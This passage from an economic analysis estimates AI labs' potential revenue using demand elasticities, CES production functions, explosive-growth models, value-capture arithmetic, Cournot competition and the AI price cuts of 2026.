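The calculations above assume that customers buy the same amount of work as before. Amodei makes the same assumption in his footnote, but adds that demand would almost certainly grow as labour became cheaper. Fortune (2026) reports that he has also cited the Jevons paradox. The 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Similarly, if AI makes a lawyer ten times as productive, legal services get cheaper and people who could never afford a lawyer may start to use one.

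Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If e is constant and the price falls from the full wage to a fraction p of it, customers buy p^(−e) times as much work. They pay p for each unit, so

spending = old wage bill × p × p^(−e) = old wage bill × p^(1−e)

With p = 0.2, spending is 0.2 times the old wage bill if e is 0, equal to it if e is 1, and five times as large if e is 2. The table applies the same calculation to the $20 trillion of remote work, assuming AI does all of it, and adds a much lower price and an elasticity of 0.5.

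| Elasticity (e) | Spending at 20% of the wage | Spending at 2% of the wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
| 0.5 | $8.9 trillion | $2.8 trillion |
| 1 | $20 trillion | $20 trillion |
| 2 | $100 trillion | $1,000 trillion |

The bottom row can't apply to today's economy. The world produces about $120 trillion a year, and customers would not spend five sixths of that on remote work, let alone eight times the total. The formula works for one service in a large economy, where a price cut leaves customers' incomes about the same. Remote work is a third of all paid work, so an elasticity of 2 would make sense only if incomes also grew enormously.

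These elasticities are illustrative, since the right value for AI work is unknown. Barnett contrasts the history of farming with that of textiles. Machines made food much cheaper to produce, but people can eat only so much, and agriculture has shrunk to 1% to 2% of US output. Powered looms made cloth cheaper too, but textiles grew into one of Britain's main industries. Remote work probably includes both kinds of work. A firm needs only one set of annual accounts however little they cost, but many firms would order far more software if it cost a fifth as much.

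When e is below 1, each price cut shrinks the market. If AI did all remote work at 2% of the wage and demand did not grow, every AI seller in the world would be competing for $400 billion a year. That is about half of the $820 billion that the two labs' own targets imply when extended to 2030. So the labs could miss their targets even if AI did all remote work. Whether the price falls that far will depend largely on competition.

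### Anthropic's $30 trillion market

Companies that are about to sell shares often tell investors their total addressable market, the annual revenue they would earn if they had every possible customer. In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the plans, reported that Anthropic was likely to put its own at more than $30 trillion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity*. Those people said Anthropic had counted all the work AI models could complete, so the estimate is based on the value of human labour rather than software spending. For comparison, 191 listed US technology companies had total revenue of $2.4 trillion last year.

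Anthropic had not yet published the number, and the Journal's sources warned that it could change. The company's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October. A company is legally responsible for what it tells investors in a prospectus, so an estimate there would deserve more weight than one reporters heard about two months earlier.

The reports don't break down the $30 trillion figure, but two other figures are close to it. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* values all the tasks that people, machines and software perform in the United States at over $30 trillion a year. Applying Dingel and Neiman's 46% share to every country's wages gives a total of $27.6 trillion. Customers would pay that much only if AI cost as much as the people it replaced, or if demand grew enough to make up for the lower price. If AI cost 20% of the wage and demand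 didn't grow, $30 trillion of work would bring in $6 trillion, which Anthropic would share with its competitors.

Several critics think the estimate is mainly a sales pitch. *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate is outlandish* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, called it nonsense and pointed out that the entire US economy produces $32.5 trillion a year. That comparison does little to refute the estimate, because Anthropic also sells to other countries and the world wage bill is twice as large as the estimate. Alex Brunicki, an investor at Backed VC, accepts counting labour where AI does a job from start to finish, as it increasingly does with code. But he doubts Anthropic's share, because customers could turn to specialised models built on cheap open ones.

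In ION Analytics' pessimistic scenario, most corporate customers switch to cheaper models, and the few who still need the best ones are too small a market to support even $200 billion of revenue for Anthropic in 2028.

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University known for valuing companies, objects to such market estimates in general. SpaceX's bankers had estimated a $22 trillion market for its AI business, xAI. Damodaran (2026), in *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, calls that figure "more hallucination than estimate". He also expects resistance to grow with the market, since AI would sell best where it eliminates the most highly paid jobs. Governments might then require employers to keep people in work that AI could do, which would reduce the share of work that AI takes over.

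But by Damodaran's own arithmetic, Anthropic would need close to $1.2 trillion in annual revenue to justify a price of $2 trillion if the AI market takes ten years to mature. That assumes it keeps 30% of revenue as profit after tax and that investors want a 10% yearly return. AI companies as a group, which Damodaran values at $5 trillion, would need about $5 trillion in annual revenue at a lower profit margin. Automating all the world's remote work at 20% of the wage would bring in only $4 trillion, so AI companies would fall short unless demand grew or they charged more.

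### Which assumptions lead to trillions?

The final table shows the frontier labs' combined revenue from $20 trillion of remote work. Their market share is 75% in every row except one, where other sellers take most of the market. If employers hand half of the work to AI, the labs can earn between $500 billion and $7.5 trillion, depending on price, demand and competition. If employers hand over only a tenth, the labs can still earn $1.5 trillion if demand grows in step with falling prices.

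| Share handed over | Price relative to the wage | Elasticity (e) | Labs' market share | Labs' yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0 | 75% | $300 billion |
| 100% | 2% | 0 | 75% | $300 billion |
| 50% | 20% | 0 | 25% | $500 billion |
| 50% | 2% | 0.5 | 75% | $1.1 trillion |
| 50% | 20% | 0 | 75% | $1.5 trillion |
| 10% | 20% | 1 | 75% | $1.5 trillion |
| 100% | 20% | 0 | 75% | $3 trillion |
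| 50% | 20% | 1 | 75% | $7.5 trillion |

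## How much would the economy grow, and what would it pay for AI?

The wage bill measures what employers pay for work today. If AI did much of that work, the economy would also produce more, and customers would have more to spend. Sizing AI revenue from output allows for this:

revenue = output × share of output paid for AI × labs' share of those payments

World output is about $120 trillion a year, so the labs would need to collect 1.7% of it to earn $2 trillion. In an economy ten times as large, they would need only 0.17%. But the share paid for AI could shrink as the economy grows, as farming's share did, so forecasting the labs' revenue requires estimating the size of the economy and AI's share of it together.

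### Output when remote work becomes abundant

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine to make output. Barnett's analysis for Epoch AI uses one with two inputs, remote work R and in-person work N:

Y = A[aR^ρ + (1 − a)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, A is the level of technology, and a is the weight of remote work. The number ρ determines how easily one kind of work can replace the other. It is easier to interpret as the elasticity of substitution:

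σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

If remote work becomes 1% cheaper relative to in-person work, employers raise the ratio of remote to in-person work by about σ%. This relationship comes from the CES ("constant elasticity of substitution") function, so named because σ stays the same however much of each input there is.

Suppose AI makes architects' drawings almost free. If σ is below 1, extra drawings soon add little to construction output, because there are only so many builders. If σ is above 1, construction firms find ways around the shortage of builders, for example by designing houses that need far fewer hours of work on site.

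Barnett sets *a* to 0.34, the estimated share of US job tasks that people can do remotely, and multiplies remote work by 100 to 1,000. That would take tens of billions of digital workers running in data centres. Barnett also assumes half the people who lose remote jobs move to in-person ones. Of every 100 workers, 34 start in remote work and 17 of them switch, so the number of in-person workers grows from 66 to 83, a factor of 1.26.

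With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1. If output and both inputs are measured as multiples of today's level, A is 1, and a hundredfold increase in remote work gives

Y = 1 / (0.34/100 + 0.66/1.26) = 1 / (0.003 + 0.524) = 1.9

Output roughly doubles. Almost all of the denominator now comes from in-person work, so a thousandfold increase in remote work would add less than 1% more. With σ = 10, output grows more than tenfold. Over a decade, doubling would mean growth of just over 7% a year, and a tenfold rise more than 25%. Barnett considers the tenfold rise probable and does not rule out a hundredfold one.

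### Which elasticity is realistic?

Barnett's case for a high elasticity begins with how little US output fell when so many workers went remote in 2020. Output fell by about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that fall came from millions of people who had stopped working. If remote work were a poor replacement for in-person work, Barnett reasons, output should have fallen further. Fitting the CES function to these data gives σ = 12.9, though Barnett warns against trusting the exact number, since it relies on one country's data since 2008 and the model isn't robust.

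A more basic problem is that the pandemic may only show that much office work could always have been done remotely. Accountants working from home are not evidence that accounting can replace bricklaying. Barnett replies that this reading leads to the same conclusion, because AI could then take over a larger share of work.

That reply is only partly right. Suppose the elasticity σ is 0.5, and remote work increases a hundredfold while in-person work stays the same. Output then doubles if half of all work is remote, compared with a 1.5-fold rise if 34% is. A tenfold rise would still require a high elasticity.

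Research on skilled and unskilled labour provides a second source of evidence, since remote jobs tend to require a degree. Barnett cites a review of 682 estimates from 72 studies, most of which put the elasticity between 1 and 3. Studies with low estimates seem to have been more likely to be published, and correcting for this gives a value near 4. But skill is only a rough proxy for remote work, since surgeons and site engineers are highly skilled and work in person. The studies also cover economies in which the number of graduates rose gradually, so their estimates may not hold for a hundredfold increase.

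Barnett's pessimistic value is 0.5, a common estimate of the elasticity of substitution between food and everything else. Other goods are poor substitutes for food, since people who are starving gain little from cheap refrigerators. Barnett thinks remote and in-person work can replace each other more easily. The official output figures for 2020 may also miss a fall in the quality of services, which would make the pandemic evidence look too favourable. But the function assumes that doubling every input exactly doubles output, and it leaves out the new technology that a larger workforce would invent. Barnett therefore considers even the optimistic case conservative in that respect.

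### What AI would be paid

Barnett doesn't calculate how much of the extra output would go to the sellers of AI, but the same function gives an answer. In a competitive market, an input earns its marginal product, which is the extra output from one more unit of it. Differentiating Y with respect to R gives the pay for one unit of remote work. Multiplying by R and dividing by Y gives remote work's share of output:

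share = aR^ρ / [aR^ρ + (1 − a)N^ρ]

The example below applies this to the US economy of $31 trillion. Remote work increases a hundredfold, in-person work stays the same, and a is 0.34. AI does at least 99% of the remote work, so for simplicity it gets all the pay. With σ = 0.5:

output = 1 / (0.0034 + 0.66) = 1.51 times today's

share = 0.0034 / 0.6634 = 0.51%

payment = $31 trillion × 1.51 × 0.0051 = about $240 billion a year

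| σ | Output compared with today | Share paid for AI | Payment per year | Price compared with today's wage for the same work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 0.5% | $240 billion | 0.02% |
| 0.75 | 2.5 times | 10% | $7.9 trillion | 0.7% |
| 1 | 4.8 times | 34% | $50 trillion | 4.8% |
| 2 | 16 times | 84% | $430 trillion | 41% |
| 10 | 31 times | 97% | $940 trillion | 89% |

When σ is 1, the function becomes Y = A × R^a × N^(1−a). Output rises by a factor of 100^0.34 = 4.8, and AI's share stays at 34% no matter how much AI there is.

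In the top row, AI adds almost $16 trillion a year to US output, but the payment for AI is $240 billion, less than OpenAI alone hopes to earn in 2030. Nearly all the gain goes to people who do in-person work, because their work is now the scarce input. But the result is very sensitive to σ, and at 0.6 the payment rises to $1.3 trillion. Published estimates of σ for various kinds of work range from 0.3 to about 4, so we can't use the function to tell whether the labs' revenue targets are too low unless we know σ much more precisely.

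The hundredfold increase is also an assumption, and a strange one at σ = 0.5, because sellers' combined revenue would fall as they expanded. A tenfold increase would bring in $2.2 trillion, a hundredfold one $240 billion and a thousandfold one $24 billion. At a hundredfold, a year of work that once cost $60,000 would sell for about $14. If running the AI cost more than that, companies would stop adding it well before the increase reached a hundredfold. If costs kept the price at 2% of the old wage, for example, remote work would grow about tenfold, and customers would pay roughly $2.1 trillion a year for it.

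Two simplifications make the payments look too large. The function leaves out machines, buildings and land, so it treats all $31 trillion as pay for work. Labour receives about 60% of US income, and scaling the payments to match would cut $240 billion to about $145 billion. The lower rows also leave out any shortage of electricity, materials or space. A payment of $940 trillion is almost eight times what the whole world now produces, so that row only shows whether payments would rise or fall if AI could easily replace in-person work.

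### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

The scenarios from Anthropic's economists, one of which has AI doing nearly a third of US work by 2030, come from a more detailed model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September 2026, so a company that would profit from fast growth is behind it, although it carries a disclaimer that the views in it are not necessarily Anthropic's. Its co-author Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, is among the best-known sceptics of an imminent growth explosion.

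Korinek and colleagues treat the US economy as a large collection of tasks, again with σ = 0.5. In their model, AI's effect depends mainly on three numbers: the share of tasks it can affect, the share of that work for which people actually use it, and how much it lowers the cost. For mid-2026, the paper starts by assuming that AI can affect 14% of tasks and that people use it for 10% of that work, so 1.4% of all US work is done with AI.

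A rule of thumb then links these numbers to productivity:

productivity gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of work done with AI × cost saving

In the "substantial" scenario, this is 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or about 3%. The 0.45 is a 36% cost reduction expressed as a logarithm. GDP rises by more than 3% because AI also makes it worthwhile to invest in more equipment.

| Scenario for the start of 2030 | Work done with AI | Fall in its cost | GDP compared with no AI | GDP growth over the past year | US GDP (2025 prices) |
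|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 26% | +1.6% | 2.4% | $34.1 trillion |
| Substantial | 12% | 36% | +8.3% | 5.4% | $36.3 trillion |
| Extreme | 30% | 55% | +32% | 15.4% | $44.4 trillion |

In the extreme scenario, AI does 90% of its work without a person, and no new tasks appear for people to do. Growth of 15% a year would be the fastest in the United States since the Second World War, but it is half the usual threshold for explosive growth.

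The paper gives no figure for spending on AI, but its equations imply one for the work that AI takes over completely. In the extreme scenario this is 27% of what people used to do (90% of 30%). Labour received 60% of income, so this work accounted for about 16% of all spending. AI does it for roughly half the old cost, after allowing for the higher price of equipment. With σ = 0.5, a task's share of spending changes with the square root of its relative cost:

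share of output = 16.2% × √0.52 = 11.7%

payment = $44.4 trillion × 11.7% = about $5.2 trillion a year

The same calculation gives about $1.6 trillion in the substantial scenario and $350 billion in the modest one. These sums cover everything needed to do the work, including chips and buildings, so the labs would receive only part of them. They exclude spending on AI that assists workers. The $1.6 trillion would come from US customers alone, in a scenario where unemployment rises only to 4.6%. If the labs collected most of it, their revenue could far exceed their targets without a transformed economy.

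The extreme scenario's $5.2 trillion is over four times the $1.2 trillion that results from pricing AI at 20% of the wage and holding demand fixed, because the model's AI costs about half as much as people do and customers buy about 80% more of the work. Price also explains why AI revenue reaches trillions in the model but only $240 billion in the hundredfold example, which has the same elasticity. A low elasticity reduces AI sellers' revenue most when prices fall very far. Real AI prices are likely to end up below half the human cost, so $5.2 trillion is probably too high for the amount of work the scenario assumes.

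The growth figures are uncertain in both directions. GDP in the extreme scenario is 21% higher than it would be without AI if investors can't easily supply new equipment, and 43% higher if they can supply any amount at the usual return. The model leaves out capable robots and any feedback in which AI research makes AI itself better. In the model, faster research in general adds less than 1% to the stock of ideas by 2030. Anthropic lists unresolved criticisms from economists who read a draft. Some thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, and more than one thought the team had underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress.

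### How growth could become explosive

In models that produce growth of 30% a year or more, AI and robots can usually replace nearly all human labour, including in-person work. In an early version from the late 2010s, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones found that growth could speed up without limit if machines took over both the production of goods and the research that improves it. They also found that a few tasks that resist improvement could prevent this, even if almost everything else were automated.

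The case for explosive growth depends on a feedback loop between output and ideas. A country with twice as many workers and machines can double its output by copying what it already does. The extra workers also come up with new ideas, which everyone can use at once, so output more than doubles. For most of history, higher output supported a larger population, which had more ideas, and growth slowly accelerated. This loop stopped around 1900, as birth rates fell in richer countries. Tom Davidson argued in a 2021 report that AI could restart it, because a society can build more AI workers as it gets richer. Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30%, assuming that sufficiently advanced AI is developed.

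Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, set out the conditions in symbols. In their simplest model machines do all the work:

Y = A × K^β

K is the stock of machines and computers, A is the level of technology, and β measures how much output grows when K grows but technology doesn't. If doubling K doubles output, β is 1. Technology improves with research spending, but ideas get harder to find. The ratio λ/φ measures how strongly technology responds to research in the long run. Growth keeps accelerating if

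λ/φ + β > 1

The best available estimate of λ/φ for the US economy is 0.32, so doubling research raises technology by about 25%. The condition then holds for any β above 0.68. With β = 1, doubling both machines and research multiplies output by 2 × 1.25, or 2.5. An economy that reinvests a constant share of its output then grows faster as it gets larger. In the model, output becomes infinite within a finite time, but in practice land, energy or something else would run short first.

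Erdil and Besiroglu also show that explosive growth doesn't require any new ideas. If AI workers are cheap enough to build, the workforce can simply grow very fast. In this version, growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost of one AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that society saves and invests. They estimate the cost from the computing that the human brain performs, which they take to be about 10^15 operations a second. At 2023 hardware prices, enough computing for one worker cost about $15,000. The condition then requires s to be at least 20%, which is within the historical range for Western countries.

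The result depends heavily on the estimate of how much computing it takes to match a human brain. If an AI worker needed ten times as much computing, society would have to invest its entire output to grow at 30%. If the cost were a tenth of the estimate, investing 4% would be enough. The calculation also requires robots to be about as cheap as digital workers, which can't do physical work.

A third route is a short burst, in which the economy reaches a ceiling on output quickly. In Barnett's pessimistic case, automation raises output 1.9-fold. If that took ten years, it would add 7% a year to growth. If it took two, it would mean growth of 38% a year, which counts as explosive even though it would soon end.

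After reviewing nine counterarguments, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by the end of the century at about even. They take regulation and shortages of land and energy seriously. Their main complaint about other objections is that critics rarely give numbers. For instance, some input may eventually hold growth back, but critics need to show that it would do so before growth reaches 30%.

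*GATE* (2025), a simulation model from Epoch AI, follows a loop in which investment buys computing power and better algorithms, these let AI do more tasks, and the extra output funds more investment. Users set the difficult assumptions themselves, such as how much computing power full automation needs and how easily tasks can substitute for one another. The model makes rapid construction expensive and can include a fixed input such as land. But it leaves out the supply of training data and treats jobs as a fixed list of tasks that AI automates in order. A single planner makes all the investment decisions for the good of consumers, so the model has no competing AI companies and can't be used to estimate what they would charge.

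### The case for slower growth

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and arrived at 0.7 points. Acemoglu uses the same rule of thumb as the Anthropic Institute paper, multiplying the share of work that AI affects by the cost saving, so a small estimate mostly reflects an assumption that AI will do little of the economy's work within ten years. When he made his estimate, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of less than $7 billion. His estimate is a reasonable warning that adoption may be slow, but it has little bearing on what would happen if AI did nearly all remote work.

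Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford have an objection that applies even if AI becomes extremely capable. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, compare tasks to the links of a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that now account for a share s of the economy, while everything else stays the same. Output then rises by a factor of

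(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

They prefer σ = 0.3, at which perfectly automating software, about 2% of the US economy, would raise output by less than 1%. Perfectly automating all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise it by less than 20%. With σ = 0.5, automating cognitive work would raise output by 50%, and with σ = 0.75, output would reach 3.4 times its original level. The same formula explains the top row of the payment table. With s = 0.34 and σ = 0.5, output can reach at most 1.52 times its original level, and a hundredfold increase in remote work brings it to 1.51 times.

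The value of 0.3 comes mainly from studies of how easily machines replace workers, which give estimates of roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as an upper limit for σ between tasks, because firms can also respond to cheaper machines by giving them new tasks. The same reasoning partly reconciles their number with Barnett's. A single task may be hard to do without, but over some years a company can redesign how it works, and remote work as a whole may then replace in-person work more easily than one task replaces another. A low σ is therefore more plausible for the first few years than for the long run.

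In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of automation in US business since 1950. If all machines instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income in this faster scenario becomes infinite around 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. Here Jones and Tonetti agree with believers in explosive growth that it can happen, but disagree about how long it would take.

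Nobody had recorded which tasks US firms automated in which decade, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate this for their history. They call this measurement "heroic" and describe the whole paper as preliminary. In their baseline, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

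In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) expects growth to speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. Conversable Economist (2026) finds this persuasive in *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* and stresses that Jones accepts that AI will keep improving rapidly. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously each takes such bottlenecks.

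The main reply is that weak links can disappear quickly. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) considers much of Jones's view sensible but expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes. It therefore forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. In a 2026 model by Davidson, Korinek and two co-authors, as summarised by *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), growth can still run away despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. It is very uncertain whether physical work can be automated that fast. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, making machines infinitely good at 95% of the economy would raise output only 3.6-fold with σ = 0.3, so larger gains depend on the last 5%.

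The history of spending on computers may be the sceptics' most useful evidence about the labs' revenue in 2030. Jones and Tonetti report that chips hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If the elasticity is below 1, this share should fall as computers get cheaper. But US output in dollars has roughly tripled since 2000, so the amount paid for computers has about doubled. If customers paid the same 3% of today's US economy for AI, its sellers would take in about $930 billion a year.

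## How much of the value would the labs collect?

In its prospectus, Anthropic cites the more than $40 trillion of economic value that knowledge workers generate each year. Lorica (2026) warns in *Anthropic's IPO* that this is not the same as the revenue available to AI companies. If AI does work that would have cost a firm $60,000 and the lab charges $3,000 for it, the firm keeps the other $57,000, unless competition forces it to pass the saving on to its customers. The lab's capture share, its revenue as a fraction of the work's full value, is then 5%.

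### Following the customer's money

Suppose a law firm pays $100 for a tool that reviews contracts. The company that makes the tool keeps $40 and spends $60 on Claude, which it buys through a cloud marketplace. The marketplace keeps $12, but Anthropic reports revenue gross, so it books the full $60. Anthropic spends $35 on computing, and the data-centre owner spends $20 of that on chips and other equipment.

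| Company | Revenue | Paid to other companies in the chain | Kept for its own costs and profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application company | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Lab | $60 | $47 | $13 |
| Cloud marketplace | $12 | – | $12 |
| Data-centre owner | $35 | $20 | $15 |
| Makers of chips and equipment | $20 | – | $20 |
| Total | $227 | | $100 |

The companies report $227 of revenue between them, although the law firm spent only $100. Adding up the sales of labs, cloud providers and chipmakers to estimate the size of "the AI market" therefore counts the same money several times. The last column counts each dollar only once.

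Most of these amounts are invented because the real ones are secret. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) complain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that the company reveals neither what it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft nor what it earns through each. The $35 for computing is realistic, though, because Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of its revenue.

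The lab's $13 has to cover salaries and everything else, and in that quarter it wasn't enough for Anthropic, which had operating expenses of $17.5 billion and revenue of $17 billion. Nolan reports that the loss came mainly from computing capacity bought at short notice, which costs far more than capacity under long contracts, and from $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding the donation charges and stock-based pay, Anthropic had an operating margin of 15%. None of this affects whether the revenue targets prove too low, because a lab could take in $1 trillion of revenue and still lose money.

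### Pricing near cost or near the wage

How much customers pay for AI depends on competition. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), a study by the nonprofit research organisation RAND, compares two extremes, one in which monopolists set the price of AI and one in which AI is sold at cost. It simulates how each would affect US taxes in an economy where AI replaces all human labour and in a transition where it replaces 10% of the workforce. In each case, displaced workers either find new jobs or don't.

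If monopolists own most of the AI, most of the wages it replaces become business profits. If anyone can get highly capable AI for about what it costs to run, new suppliers undercut many existing firms, so prices fall and little profit remains. The gain then goes to people who buy the cheaper goods and still have an income.

The labs' revenue can differ more than tenfold between the two regimes. If the AI that does the same $60,000 of work costs $3,000 to run, a lab that charges $50,000 captures 83% of the value, while one that charges only the running cost captures 5%. RAND's monopoly case doesn't show how much the labs would get, because "business profits" could also go to the banks and hospitals that use AI instead of paying staff. The growth models leave this question out by assuming that AI earns its marginal product.

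A lab can charge close to the wage only while the customer's best alternative is a person. Once another AI can do the job, the limit is

highest price = rival's price + extra value of the better model

Suppose a correctly finished task is worth $100, a rival model charges $1 per task and gets 90% right, and the lab's model gets 99% right. The better model is worth $9 more per task, so the lab can charge at most $10, even though a person might have charged $80. If the rival improves to 98%, the limit drops to $2. The lab can charge a larger premium where mistakes do more harm, as in surgery planning or bank security.

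### Would a few sellers keep prices up?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, asked Amodei early in 2026 how AI labs would ever make a profit. Amodei compared AI with cloud computing, where three or four companies share the market because entry takes enormous capital and rare skills. Anyone investing $100 billion in a new competitor would be betting that it could match the incumbents' expertise, and its entry would lower the profits that attracted the investment. Amodei also thinks models differ from one another more than cloud services do, so customers can't simply swap Claude for GPT or Gemini.

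Amodei called the expected outcome a Cournot equilibrium. In Cournot's model, each seller decides how much to supply, and the price depends on the total. A seller that expands earns money on the extra units but lowers the price of everything it already sells. One of ten equal sellers bears only a tenth of the loss from the lower price, while a monopolist bears all of it, so the smaller seller has more reason to expand, and the price ends up closer to cost.

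For a numerical example, suppose that customers buy no AI work if it costs as much as a person. If it were free, they would use an amount that would cost $20 trillion at today's wages, and demand follows a straight line in between. Let p be the price of AI and c the cost of running it, both as fractions of the wage. With n equal sellers,

work bought = $20 trillion × (1 − p)

p = (1 + n × c) / (n + 1)

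If running costs are 10% of the wage and there are three sellers, p is 1.3 / 4, or 32.5%. Customers buy $13.5 trillion of work, measured at today's wages, and pay $4.4 trillion for it. The capture share in the table is revenue divided by the work's value to customers, which averages halfway between the price and the full wage.

| Sellers | Price as a share of the wage | Revenue | Left after running costs | Capture share | Revenue if running costs are only 1% of the wage |
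|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | $5.0 trillion | $4.1 trillion | 71% | $5.0 trillion |
| 3 | 32.5% | $4.4 trillion | $3.0 trillion | 49% | $3.8 trillion |
| 10 | 18% | $3.0 trillion | $1.3 trillion | 31% | $1.8 trillion |
| Price equal to cost | 10% | $1.8 trillion | nothing | 18% | $0.2 trillion |

Going from one seller to three reduces revenue by only 11%, so the labs don't need a monopoly to exceed their targets. Cheaper computing reduces revenue only slightly when there are three sellers, but the same improvement cuts it by almost 90% when the price equals cost.

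The example also shows why entry costs matter so much to Amodei's argument. Each of the ten sellers has about $134 billion a year left for training, research and staff. If keeping up with the best models costs more than that, some of them will have to drop out.

Cournot's model suits companies that commit to capacity before they know the price. Anthropic does this, typically contracting for computing 12 to 18 months ahead. But Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline that must pay for its planes whether or not the seats are full, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. A lab with idle chips gains from any sale that covers the small extra cost of serving one more customer. If two labs with similar models both have spare capacity, they can undercut each other until the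 price is close to that cost, even in a market with only three sellers.

### Patel's objections

Patel pointed out that AI already had three leading firms and that they weren't making a profit. Amodei answered with made-up round numbers. A model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, for a lifetime profit of $2 billion. But that same year the company also spends $10 billion training a successor, so it loses $7 billion. The company should stop losing money on profitable models once training budgets stop growing so fast. Amodei expects that to happen because computing has been tripling every year, and no economy can keep up with that.

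Anthropic's results since then mostly support Amodei. Lorica calculates that the company took in about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic made its first operating profit that quarter, $974 million after paying to train new models. Its revenue per dollar spent on computing fell to $1.72 in the third quarter.

Patel's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that customers pay extra for a frontier model only because the alternatives are worse. Patel said a lab that stopped training would make a profit for two months, then lose its margin because it no longer had the best model. The labs could therefore never let training level off and keep their profits. Amodei disagreed and cited the cloud companies, whose margins are moderate but not zero. The comparison is imperfect because data centres can't be copied and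 given away, as several companies do with models that are not far behind the best.

Patel added that AI research depends mostly on raw intelligence, which powerful AI would make abundant, and that few technologies spread as fast as new AI algorithms. Amodei had already conceded that if AI systems can build AI models, that ability could spread through the whole economy. In that case, Amodei said, every industry, not just AI, would lose its protection from competitors. A lab could still miss its revenue target if this happened early, but Amodei expects it to happen well after AI becomes powerful enough to bring in trillions.

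### The price cuts of 2026

On 22 September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the cuts that led up to that day. The prices below are per million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Cached input is text that the model has already read in the same job.

| Date | Model | Input | Output | Cached input |
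|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 | $0.50 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $25 | $0.50 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol (temporary cut) | $4 | $20 | $0.40 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.20 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.20 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.10 |

Both labs said they were passing on savings from more efficient models. If so, their margins need not have suffered. But Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at the expense-management company Ramp, told Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, that the two labs were in a price war that was making it harder for them to profit from AI. Woolf also thinks the labs are responding to each other, and notes that a programmer can often switch models by changing a single setting.

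Anthropic's accounts can't yet show who is right, because the September price cuts affected only the last nine days of the third quarter. Revenue that quarter was 1.72 times computing costs, down from 2.08. Without the $600 million of price cuts and discounts, the ratio would have been 1.78, so the cuts and discounts explain only about a sixth of the decline.

The run-rates for October are more informative about demand. Anthropic's rose 14% in its first full month at the new prices, so usage must have grown faster than prices fell. OpenAI's barely changed, although the company had halved the price of Sol. Data from Vercel, which routes requests to many companies' models, support the optimists' view. The average price per token fell to 43% of its April level, and Woolf reports that total spending still rose.

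The strongest competition comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A lab can't charge much more than it costs to run one of these models unless its own model is better. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released V4 Flash in April at 14 cents for a million input tokens and 28 cents for a million output tokens. OpenAI's small model, Luna, cost $1 and $6 for the same amounts in June. OpenAI cut those prices by 80% in July, then released a successor in September at 10 cents and 50 cents. A drop of at least 90% in three months looks like pricing near cost. In *最高降50%，OpenAI、Anthropic同日降价推新模型*, an article from the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) attributes the American labs' new focus on price partly to market share lost to Chinese open models, and reports that OpenAI calls its September cut permanent.

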